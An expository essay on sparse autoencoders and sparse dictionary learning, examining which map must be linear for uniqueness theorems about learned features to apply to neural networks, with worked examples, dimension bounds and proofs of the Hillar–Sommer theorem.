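# Which map is assumed linear when sparse dictionaries are claimed to be unique

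## Activations, features and sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, often a language model, to split each state into a few parts that a person can interpret. SAEs are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Some researchers regard the parts as a convenient description. Others hope that the parts are the network's own units and that there is only one correct way to split each state. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) supports the second view with uniqueness theorems about sparse linear models. Whether those theorems apply to real networks depends on which map has to be linear.

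### Activations and feature directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a test case. The activation at layer 12 of this model has 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word).

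A single one of these numbers seldom has a clear meaning, since it may rise for several unrelated kinds of input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore describe activations in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input with a numerical value for each input, such as how formal a sentence is, or whether it is in French. On their account each feature has a fixed direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

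h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ, or in short h = Az

Here h is the activation, z is the list of feature values, and A is the matrix whose columns are the directions a₁ to aₙ. A is called a dictionary, and its columns are called atoms.

The best-known support for this picture comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction. But the picture is a hypothesis, and early results for it did not always hold on other tests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

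The sum can have more terms than the space has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a reading taken along one also picks up a little of every other active feature. This effect is called interference.

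*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. If feature values are never negative, setting the negative readings to zero recovers the true values exactly. But if all three features have the value 1, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

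Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. A sparse code is a list of feature values, most of which are zero. Its support is the set of positions of its nonzero entries, and it is k-sparse if it has at most k nonzero entries. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on every input, the network kept only the two most important, but when each feature was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

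### The sparse autoencoder

In a real network nobody knows A or z. Only the activations are observable, and an SAE is a device for estimating the other two from them. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an activation:

encoder: ẑ = σ(Wh + b)

decoder: ĥ = Âẑ + c

The hats mark estimates. W and Â are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that leaves many entries at zero. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, Â, b and c to make the following quantity small on average over a large stock of activations:

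‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the absolute values in the code, weighted by λ. Longer atoms with smaller code values would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the usual recipe fixes every atom's length at one, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of each code. The SAEs that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained on Pythia-160M had 4,096 atoms for the 768 dimensions and used 40 atoms per token.

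The decoder has the same form as h = Az, apart from the constant c, so the assumption that activations are sums of feature directions is built into the SAE's design. The training objective does not refer to the true features, so an SAE can score well on both terms of the objective and still learn the wrong directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovering a given hidden structure as a separate goal from reconstructing activations well with few atoms.

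### Why activations alone do not fix the directions

Suppose that h = Az holds exactly, with no noise, and take any invertible matrix M of matching size. Then

(AM⁻¹)(Mz) = A(M⁻¹M)z = Az = h

The dictionary AM⁻¹ with the codes Mz rebuilds every activation as well as the original pair does. More data does not help distinguish the two pairs, because AM⁻¹Mz = Az for each activation.

A rotation in two dimensions illustrates this. Let the true atoms be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that code and activation coincide, and let M be the rotation by about 53° with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are also the new atoms. The activation (5, 0) is five times the first true atom. In the new dictionary, it is three times the first atom plus four times the second: (1.8, −2.4) + (3.2, 2.4) = (5, 0).

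| Activation | True code | Rotated code | Penalty, true code | Penalty, rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 | 7 |
| (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | 5 | 7 |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) | 10 | 8 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three activations without error, and linear probing, another common check, would not distinguish them either. A linear probe is a weighted sum of code entries, fitted to predict some property. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) contains a short proof that any such probe has an exact counterpart on the rotated code, so a probe with access to the whole code does equally well before and after the rotation.

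Sparsity breaks the tie between the two dictionaries. In the first two rows, the true dictionary needs one atom and the rotated one needs two, and the penalty is lower for the true code. In the third row, where both features are active, the penalty is lower for the rotated code. If a share q of the inputs has both features active and the rest have only one, the average penalty is 5 + 5q for the true dictionary and 7 + q for the rotated one, so the true dictionary has a lower penalty than this particular rotation only when q is below one half. Whether the true dictionary has the lower penalty therefore depends on how often the features are active together in the data.

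A scatter plot shows the same thing. When most activations contain a single feature, the points form streaks out from the origin, and the atoms should lie along these streaks. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In the 1940s, he looked for such streaks in plots of test data, rotated the axes by hand to line up with them, and advised caution when no streaks appeared.

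Streaks can also reveal more directions than there are dimensions. The three features at 120° form three streaks in a plane if only one is active at a time. If every input activates two of them, the points spread over the whole plane, and many other sets of three directions could rebuild each point from two atoms. The uniqueness theorems state how sparse and varied the codes must be for only one dictionary to fit the data.

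### Identifiability and its two senses

Even very sparse data leave some freedom. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) lists two ambiguities that no method can remove: the order of the features is arbitrary, and an atom can be doubled in length if its code values are halved. Neither affects which property an atom stands for. A dictionary is therefore identifiable if the data fix it up to reordering and rescaling. In symbols, any other dictionary A′ that fits the data equally well under the same sparsity limit must have the form

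A′ = APD, with codes z′ = D⁻¹P⁻¹z

where P is a permutation matrix, which shuffles the columns, and D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which stretches, shrinks or flips them. The rotation in the table is not of this form, since it mixes the two features.

"Identifiable" has two senses in this literature, and *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives them separate names. Statistical identifiability means that independent training runs arrive at the same result, up to the harmless changes. Structural identifiability means that the result matches the hidden quantities that generated the data. The paper illustrates the difference with a straight line fitted to data from a curved relationship. With enough data, everyone who fits the line gets the same slope, even though the true relationship has no single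 slope.

Runs that find the true features must agree, since two conflicting dictionaries cannot both be right, but runs can also agree on the wrong features. On a real network, researchers can measure agreement directly, but they cannot directly measure whether the runs found the true features, because those are unknown.

Measurements of how consistently SAEs learn the same features are mixed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that two runs shared 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in almost none. In SAEs with the ReLU and the penalty term, 81% of features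 were stable at a similar sparsity, but these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Stable atoms also do not guarantee stable codes. In the Pythia-160M experiments, matched atoms from two TopK runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would mean identical directions), but the sets of atoms that the two runs used for the same token overlapped by only about 40%.

Part of this instability looks like the rotation problem on a small scale. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 with their own directions and 20 crowded into a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, as different runs found similar planes but different directions within them. The experiment shows that crowding is enough to cause this instability, but not that it explains every unstable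 feature in GPT-2.

Artificial data also allow a test of structural identifiability. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 points from a known dictionary of 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with three atoms active per point, and scored SAEs by the average absolute cosine similarity between learned and true atoms. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard ones 0.63. Agreement between runs increased with similarity to the true atoms, and Song and colleagues propose using it as a proxy for that similarity. This is reasonable for these data, which were generated as sparse sums of fixed directions, but for a trained network that premise still needs to be shown. Results on GPT-2 give a further reason for caution, because the standard SAEs agreed with each other more than the TopK SAEs did, despite being worse at recovering the true atoms in the artificial data.

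The uniqueness theorems are meant to provide a reason, which such measurements cannot, to think that a dictionary that fits is the true one. They assume the linear equation h = Az. But a neural network applies nonlinear functions at successive layers between the input and the activation. Without these functions, a stack of layers could do no more than a single linear layer.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, passed computer-generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together through an image-recognition network. The sum of the activations for the elephant and the ball was close to the activation for the picture containing both, even though the picture generator and the network are both highly nonlinear. This raises the question of how a uniqueness theorem about linear models can apply to a nonlinear network.

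## Four maps, and the one assumed linear

The equation h = Az relates an activation h to feature values z but doesn't restrict how those values depend on the input, so a highly nonlinear network can satisfy it exactly. Understanding how requires distinguishing four maps that people often confuse when discussing sparse dictionaries.

A map is linear if adding two arguments adds their outputs, and multiplying an argument by a number multiplies the output by the same number. Many authors also use the word for a linear map plus a constant, such as an SAE's decoder.

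### The four maps

| Map | From | To | Do the uniqueness theorems assume that it is linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating map, g | latent variables | inputs | No |
| Input map, f | inputs | activations | No |
| Feature-to-activation map, A | feature values | activations | Yes |
| Readout | activations | feature values | No |

The generating map appears only in theories that posit latent variables, the hidden quantities that produced the input. For a picture, these might be the objects in the scene. Klindt and colleagues explain why this map is not linear. Adding the pixel values of an elephant picture and a ball picture gives a blurry mixture, but a picture generator given both concepts draws one scene containing both objects.

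The input map is the nonlinear network itself, from the input up to the layer under study.

The equation h = Az describes the third map, which turns a list of feature values into an activation. Elhage and colleagues write that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that "it's only the map from features to activation vectors which is linear". *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) likewise describes a feature as an often highly nonlinear pattern in the input, and the activation as a linear combination of features.

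This assumption is still strong. It requires the activation to depend on the input only through the feature values, and to depend on them linearly. Two inputs with the same feature values must therefore have the same activation. In a real network both requirements can hold only approximately, since any list of features will leave something out.

The readout maps an activation back to feature values. It can be linear, as in a linear probe, or nonlinear, as in the encoder of an SAE.

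Klindt and colleagues draw the first three maps in one diagram. A nonlinear map takes latent variables to data, another takes data to activations, and their composition is linear. This is possible if the second map undoes the nonlinearity of the first. For example, if g(z) = z³ and f(x) is twice the cube root of x, neither is linear, but f(g(z)) = 2z. Whether training leads real networks to undo the generating map is a separate question, which some theorems answer for particular kinds of data and training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives this combined linearity, f(g(z)) ≈ Az + b, as the reason for an SAE's linear decoder.

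Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the idea that inputs come from a set of true latent variables is somewhat controversial, and they compare it to belief in an ideal Platonic reality. Their argument also works if one starts instead from features that can be computed from the input. When the generating map is invertible, the two versions agree, because each latent variable is then a function of the input.

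### A nonlinear network with a linear feature-to-activation map

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Let the first feature, z₁, be 1 when both inputs are on, and let the second, z₂, be 1 when exactly one is on. The layer gives the first feature the direction (1, 0) and the second the direction (1, 1):

h = z₁(1, 0) + z₂(1, 1)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Features (z₁, z₂) | Activation h |
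|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The activation is linear in the features by construction, but not in the inputs. The activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (2, 2), while the activation for (1, 1) is (1, 0). Adding a constant would not help, because the activation for (0, 0) is zero.

A very small network can compute this layer. With r = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are on, the activation is (x₁ + x₂ − r, x₁ + x₂ − 2r). The ReLU is the only nonlinearity, and it is used to compute the features from the inputs, so the map from features to activation is linear.

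An SAE trained on this layer would receive only the last column of the table, so training it does not require assuming that the network is linear. If someone replaced the network with a lookup table that returned the same activations, training would produce the same dictionary. The uniqueness theorems likewise concern which dictionaries and sparse codes could produce a given set of activations.

The example depends on the choice of features, as Elhage and colleagues point out for linear representations in general. If the features were x₁ and x₂ themselves, the same layer would not be linear.

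### Linear representation and linear readout

The readout is also linear in this example. The second feature is the second coordinate of the activation, and the first feature is the first coordinate minus the second. The readout direction for "both on" is therefore (1, −1), although its atom is (1, 0).

The atom (1, 0) would fail as a readout direction for "both on", because projecting an activation onto it gives the first coordinate, which is 1 whether one input is on or both are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as linearly represented if it corresponds to a fixed direction and projection onto that same direction can detect it. By that definition, "both on" would not count as linearly represented here, even though h = Az holds exactly.

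Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two properties. Linear representation is the equation h = Az. Linear accessibility requires that each feature i has a probe vector bᵢ such that

|bᵢ · h − zᵢ| < ε

for every input under consideration. Here bᵢ · h is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, and ε is a fixed tolerance. The first property concerns how the layer stores features, and the second how easily a later layer or a researcher can retrieve them.

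They also show that a feature's atom and probe vector can point in very different directions. A probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the atoms of the *other* features, but it need not point along its own. In one of their constructions, all the atoms point in almost the same direction and each is nearly perpendicular to its own probe vector, yet every feature is still linearly accessible. Such arrangements need long vectors and are impossible if all atoms and probe vectors have length one and the tolerance is very small. The result is relevant to a practical confusion about SAEs, whose encoder and decoder often assign different directions to one feature. Under h = Az, the decoder's direction corresponds to the atom, and the encoder's direction is part of a readout.

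With more features than dimensions, linear representation no longer guarantees an accurate linear readout. In the earlier arrangement of three features at 120°, a ReLU removed the false readings of −½ for absent features. No probe vector can do the same. The three atoms add up to zero, so any probe vector's readings for them also add up to zero, but the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0 add up to 1. The closest possible readings are ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓, each off by ⅓. If some inputs have no active feature, adding a constant term reduces the error to ⅙ but does not eliminate it.

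Shi and colleagues give an even smaller case, in which two features share a single dimension, with h = z₁ − z₂, and each is on with probability p, independently of the other. Reading the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) gives errors only when both are on. This readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. The best linear readout explains exactly half, however rare the features are. A poor result from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is missing.

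*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for features that only a nonlinear readout can recover. The feature-to-activation map is still linear in these cases, so the term can be misleading.

A linear readout can also exist when the representation is not linear. For example, the activation (z, z²) is not linear in z, but a linear readout recovers z exactly. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that wide random networks also allow accurate linear probes.

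A ReLU is a limited kind of nonlinear readout. If two of the three features at 120° are on with value 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU identifies the right features but halves their values. Searching for the nonnegative code with the smallest sum that produces this activation gives the correct values. The candidates are (1, 1, 0) and every code made by adding the same positive amount to all three of its entries, so (1, 1, 0) has the smallest sum.

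### How many dimensions each readout needs

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to store n features when at most k are active at once, and the answer depends on the readout.

If any readout is allowed, k log(n/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. With a suitable dictionary of that size, one can recover every k-sparse code exactly by choosing, among all codes that produce the activation, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This kind of search solved the example above.

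For a linear readout, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log n dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows almost with the square of k, the number of active features, instead of in proportion to it. In both cases, if k stays fixed, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so the two cases differ mainly in how many features can be active together.

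The k² in the upper bound comes from interference. Suppose the atoms have length one and serve as their own probe vectors. If every pair of atoms overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features together shift a reading by less than ε. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of at most about √(log n / d), so this condition holds once d is about k² log n / ε².

The lower bound must hold for every choice of atoms and probe vectors. The overlaps between n probe vectors and n atoms form a matrix whose entries should be near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. Because the vectors lie in d dimensions, this matrix has rank at most d, and a low-rank matrix with a diagonal near 1 cannot have only tiny entries elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply this to every large subset of the features and find that, if d is too small, some probe vector overlaps by more than ε/k in absolute value with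 the atoms of at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features pushes the reading past ε even though the probe's own feature is absent.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active at once. They estimate that a nonlinear readout needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one 20,000, and note that a typical language-model layer, with 4,096 dimensions, falls between the two. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the gap, because they were calculated with the unknown constants in the bounds set to one, and because Shi and colleagues state the lower bound only for k that grows no faster than log n, which is about 14 for a million features.

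The lower bound also concerns the worst case, since a single readout has to work for every possible combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks for less. If the atoms are random directions, the readout only has to succeed with high probability for any one combination. The contributions of the active features then partly cancel, and the necessary number of dimensions grows with k instead of k². Without noise, a sufficient number is

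d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a million features with 100 active, a tolerance of ½ and a failure rate of 1%, this gives about 15,300 dimensions.

This bound is conservative, but 4,096 dimensions would still be too few in this example. With random atoms and 100 active features of value 1, the interference on an absent feature is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of √(100/4096), or about 0.16. Around 700 of the million absent features would then have readouts above ½, compared with 100 features that are active. Real atoms are not random, which could make the readout more or less accurate. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", whose directions may be similar because they often occur together. This similarity helps a readout on ordinary text but may cause errors on "Christmas in July".

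Adding a ReLU and a bias to the linear readout does not change the worst-case growth rate, as Garg and colleagues prove for features that are either on or off. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. If the readings after the ReLU separate inputs that have a feature from inputs that lack it, a threshold on the linear readings separates them too, and that separation alone requires nearly k² dimensions. In the 120° example, the ReLU corrected the values, but the linear readings of 1 and −½ were already enough to identify which feature was on.

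### Separable features and ε-linear features

Telling whether a feature is on or off requires less than reading its value accurately. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines a condition for each, for on-off features. A feature is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the activation is higher for every input that has the feature than for every input that lacks it. It is ε-linear if some weighted sum plus a constant is within ε of 1 whenever the feature is on and within ε of 0 whenever it is off. The second condition is essentially the linear accessibility of Garg and colleagues.

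The difference matters when a later layer has to compute with the features. Suppose activations can lie anywhere in a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the two features are "first coordinate positive" and "second coordinate positive". Each feature is linearly separable by its own coordinate. But two almost identical activations can lie on opposite sides of zero and so differ in the feature, and no weighted sum can be near 1 for one and near 0 for the other. Adding a ReLU layer doesn't solve this, because its output changes only slightly when its input does.

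Hänni and colleagues claim more than this. They state that no ReLU layer can make the feature "both coordinates positive" even linearly separable in this example. That is too strong. The smaller of the two coordinates is positive exactly when both are, and three ReLU units can compute it:

min(h₁, h₂) = ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(−h₂) − ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

The weaker conclusion, that no layer can open a gap between "on" and "off", still holds.

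With ε-linear features, the gap exists from the start. The readings of two such features add up to within 2ε of the number that are on. Subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU gives a number within 2ε of 1 if both are on, and between 0 and 2ε otherwise. The feature "both on" is therefore also readable, with twice the error. Over many layers such errors could grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues add error-reducing layers to their deep constructions.

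### Why a linear decoder does not imply a linear encoder

The decoder of an SAE is linear because it models the map from features to activations. The encoder reads the features back from the activations, and an exact readout cannot be linear when there are more features (n) than dimensions (d). Even if only one feature is ever active, each probe vector would need an overlap of 1 with its own atom and 0 with all the others. The matrix of overlaps would then be the n × n identity, which has rank n, but overlaps between vectors in d dimensions form a matrix of rank at most d.

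The exact readout has linear pieces. If the active features are known and their atoms are linearly independent, a linear formula recovers their values. Each set of active features has its own formula, and the set has to be inferred from the activation. The ReLU or TopK step in an SAE's encoder chooses the set in a single pass, whereas a search can revise its choice as it works on each activation.

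*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can recover every k-sparse code when features outnumber dimensions. An SAE can therefore have the right dictionary and still return the wrong code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this shortfall, the amortisation gap, as the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. The 2024 result is worst-case and does not rule out success on restricted sets of codes, such as nonnegative codes with one active feature in the 120° example. Encoders with several steps can do better.

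Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much the encoder contributes to SAEs' problems. They generated activations from sparse codes and a known dictionary, with up to 10,000 features, and kept certain combinations of active features out of the training data. On the held-out combinations, a simple classifier predicted whether a chosen feature exceeded ½ with about 97% accuracy when it used codes from an iterative search with the true dictionary. SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the iterative search while keeping its learned dictionary did not meaningfully improve the results, because many learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. The main obstacle in these experiments was finding the dictionary, which is the part the uniqueness theorems address.

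## What the uniqueness theorems assume and prove

Song and colleagues base their argument for unique SAE features on a theorem about sparse sums of vectors. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved it in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* while studying how one brain region could recover signals sent from another through a small number of nerve fibres. The theorem concerns dictionary learning, the problem of finding a dictionary and sparse codes that rebuild a given set of vectors. Training an SAE is one way to attempt this.

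### The premises and the conclusion

Let A be the true dictionary, with n atoms in d dimensions. The theorem has four premises:

1. Every activation is exactly h = Az, without noise.
2. Every code z has at most k nonzero entries, where k is smaller than n.
3. A satisfies the spark condition: two different k-sparse codes never give the same activation.
4. The data cover every support. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k features out of n, and for each choice the data contain k + 1 codes with random values.

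Now suppose that someone finds another dictionary B, also with n atoms, that rebuilds every activation from a k-sparse code w, so that Bw = h. Then, with probability one,

A = BPD and w = PDz

where P is a permutation matrix and D an invertible diagonal matrix, so A is identifiable. B does not have to meet any further condition. Any method that rebuilds such data perfectly from k-sparse codes has found the true features.

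The spark condition holds exactly when any 2k atoms of A are linearly independent. If some nontrivial combination of 2k atoms added up to zero, moving half the terms to the other side would give two different k-sparse codes with the same activation. A layer therefore needs at least 2k dimensions (or n, if that is fewer). The three atoms at 120° in a plane satisfy the condition for k = 1, since no two of them lie on one line. They fail it for k = 2, because they add up to zero, so the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation.

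Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* that almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies the condition. But confirming it for a particular matrix is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably does not exist. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms with k = 40 has about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms to check.

### The proof for one active feature

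When only one feature is active at a time, n activations are enough, one for each feature. Give each active feature the value 1, so that the activation for feature i is simply its atom aᵢ. Suppose that B also rebuilds each activation from a single atom. Then for every i there is a number cᵢ and an atom of B, with position π(i), such that

aᵢ = cᵢ b_π(i)

The number cᵢ cannot be zero. If it were, aᵢ would be zero, and the code for feature i would give the same activation as the code with no active feature, which the spark condition forbids.

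Two features also cannot share an atom of B. If π(i) = π(j) for two different features, then aᵢ = (cᵢ/cⱼ)aⱼ. The code with a 1 in position i and the code with cᵢ/cⱼ in position j would then give the same activation, which the spark condition rules out.

So π assigns a different atom of B to each of the n features, and since B has only n atoms, every atom is used. Putting the atoms of B in the order given by π and multiplying each by its cᵢ produces A, so A = BPD. Substituting B = AD⁻¹P⁻¹ into Az = Bw gives Az = A(D⁻¹P⁻¹w). Both z and D⁻¹P⁻¹w are 1-sparse, so they are equal by the spark condition, and the codes satisfy w = PDz.

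### The proof for several active features

When several features are active, an activation no longer lies along a single atom, so the general proof compares subspaces. Activations with the same support S are all weighted sums of the k atoms in S, so they lie in the k-dimensional subspace that those atoms span. If the feature values vary enough, any k of these activations span the whole subspace.

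Suppose the data contain k·C(n, k) activations with support S. Each also has a support in B, and there are only C(n, k) possible supports, so by the pigeonhole principle at least k of the activations share a support T in B. Those k activations span the subspace of S, and they also lie in the span of T's atoms, which has at most k dimensions. The two subspaces are therefore equal.

Hillar and Sommer prove a lemma that matching subspaces imply matching atoms. If every set of k atoms of A spans the same subspace as some set of k atoms of B, the atoms match up to order and scale. For k = 2 the subspaces are planes. Different pairs of atoms of A span different planes, and B has as many pairs as A, so every plane from B is also a plane from A. Under the spark condition, two different planes from A meet in the line of the atom that their pairs share, or only at zero if they share none. An atom b₁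 of B spans one plane with b₂ and another with b₃. Both planes contain b₁, so their pairs in A share an atom, and b₁ lies on that atom's line. For larger k, the same argument removes one atom at a time.

A sharper counting argument reduces the required number to k + 1 activations per support. With random values, k + 1 activations are linearly dependent only if they all have the same support in A. Activations that share a support in B lie in at most k dimensions, so any k + 1 of them are dependent and must share a support in A. So at most k + 1 activations can share a support in B. Since there are k + 1 activations for every available support, the activations with a given support in B are exactly those with one support in A.

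Both counts require feature values to vary. If features are only on or off, all inputs with the same support have the same activation, and one vector cannot span two or more dimensions. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such features when k > 1.

### Where the proof uses linearity

Linearity does its work in one step of the proof: the activations with support S span the same subspace as the atoms in S. Suppose that the feature-to-activation map had an extra term,

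h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₁z₂c

where c points out of the plane of a₁ and a₂. The activations with both features on would then lie on a saddle-shaped surface. In coordinates along a₁, a₂ and c, the feature values (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the activations (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2). These are linearly independent, so no plane through the origin contains all three. Any two of them still span a plane, but each pair spans a different one, and none is the plane of a₁ and a₂. The pigeonhole principle would still find activations that share a support in B, but their span would no longer reveal anything about the atoms of A. Counting z₁z₂ as a third feature makes the equation linear again, but this feature is never active without the other two, which violates the premise on supports.

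The proof starts from the vectors h and never uses the input map, which is also absent from the premises. These vectors need not come from an artificial network. The examples that Hillar and Sommer discuss include photographs and recordings from electrodes in rat brains.

In their example with photographs, the vectors are 16 × 16 pixel image patches that a random matrix has compressed to half their size. A dictionary trained on the compressed vectors looks like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovers the striped, edge-like atoms that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed photographs. The codes were right even though nobody could have interpreted the atoms by looking at them. Atoms in a language model are similar, since a list of 768 numbers has no visible meaning, and researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

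### How much data is enough

For n features with k active at a time, the sufficient number of activations is (k + 1)·C(n, k). For 20 features with 3 active, this is 4 × 1,140 = 4,560. For 16,384 features with 32 active, it is about 10¹⁰¹, more than any dataset could contain. For comparison, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on 500 million tokens.

The 4,560 samples are enough only if they are spread evenly, four to a support. If supports were drawn uniformly at random, it would take about 22,000 samples to have a 99% chance of seeing each one at least four times. A stricter version of the theorem, in which one fixed set of codes works for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, uses k·C(n, k)² activations, or 3.9 million in the small example.

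These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in simulations with few supports, the probability that their proof goes through approaches one after a small fraction of the guaranteed number of samples. The figure of 10¹⁰¹ is therefore not evidence that a large model's features are unidentifiable, but it does mean that this version of the theorem cannot justify believing they are identifiable.

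Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein had proved a similar theorem in 2006, with the same count of (k + 1)·C(n, k). As Hillar and Sommer describe it, the 2006 theorem also required the competing dictionary B to satisfy the spark condition and its codes to cover every support. Someone who had trained a dictionary would have had to check these conditions on it before applying the theorem. The later theorem's main advance was to remove them.

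### Noise and missing supports

Real activations never fit a dictionary exactly, and real texts do not contain every combination of features. Garfinkle and Hillar extend the theorem to both situations. Suppose B reconstructs every noiseless activation Az to within a distance ε, where ε is below a certain threshold. Then, after reordering and rescaling, each atom of B is within Cε of an atom of A, where the constant C depends on A and on the codes. Halving ε therefore halves this bound.

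They also replace the premise that every support occurs. A collection of supports is enough if every feature appears equally often and is the only feature common to all the supports that contain it. For example, if 16 features are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid, the supports can be the four rows and the four columns. Each feature is the only one that its row and column share, so these 8 supports can replace all 1,820 sets of four features. But the proof still relies on the pigeonhole principle and requires 5,461 activations for each of the 8 supports.

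The spark condition is also weaker, since it only has to hold for atoms in the union of two supports in the collection. Atoms that never occur together in such a union may be linearly dependent. B may also have more atoms than the true dictionary, which matters in practice because nobody knows how many features a layer represents. In the grid example, B is guaranteed to contain one fewer true atom for each extra atom it has.

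Checking whether a real layer meets the threshold for ε is hard, because in general there is no efficient way to compute C.

### The encoder and the exact theorem

Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE brings it closer to satisfying the theorem's premises. The TopK step makes every code k-sparse, and the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction. For the spark condition, they rely on what they call the round-trip property, which means that if the decoder turns a k-sparse code into an activation, the encoder turns that activation back into the same code. This property implies the spark condition because an encoder can return only one code for each activation.

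But one linear map followed by a ReLU cannot achieve this exact recovery when features outnumber dimensions and k is at least 2. The proof in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* starts with one feature active at a time, with value 1. Before the ReLU, the encoder's reading must then be 1 for the active feature and zero or less for every other feature, which the ReLU sets to zero. When features i and j are both active with value 1, linearity makes the reading for i equal to 1 plus the reading that atom j alone produces for i. This sum must be 1, so atom j must produce a reading of exactly zero for i. The same holds for every pair, so the table of readings must be the n × n identity matrix. That matrix has rank n, but linear readings from d dimensions have rank at most d, which also rules out a purely linear readout.

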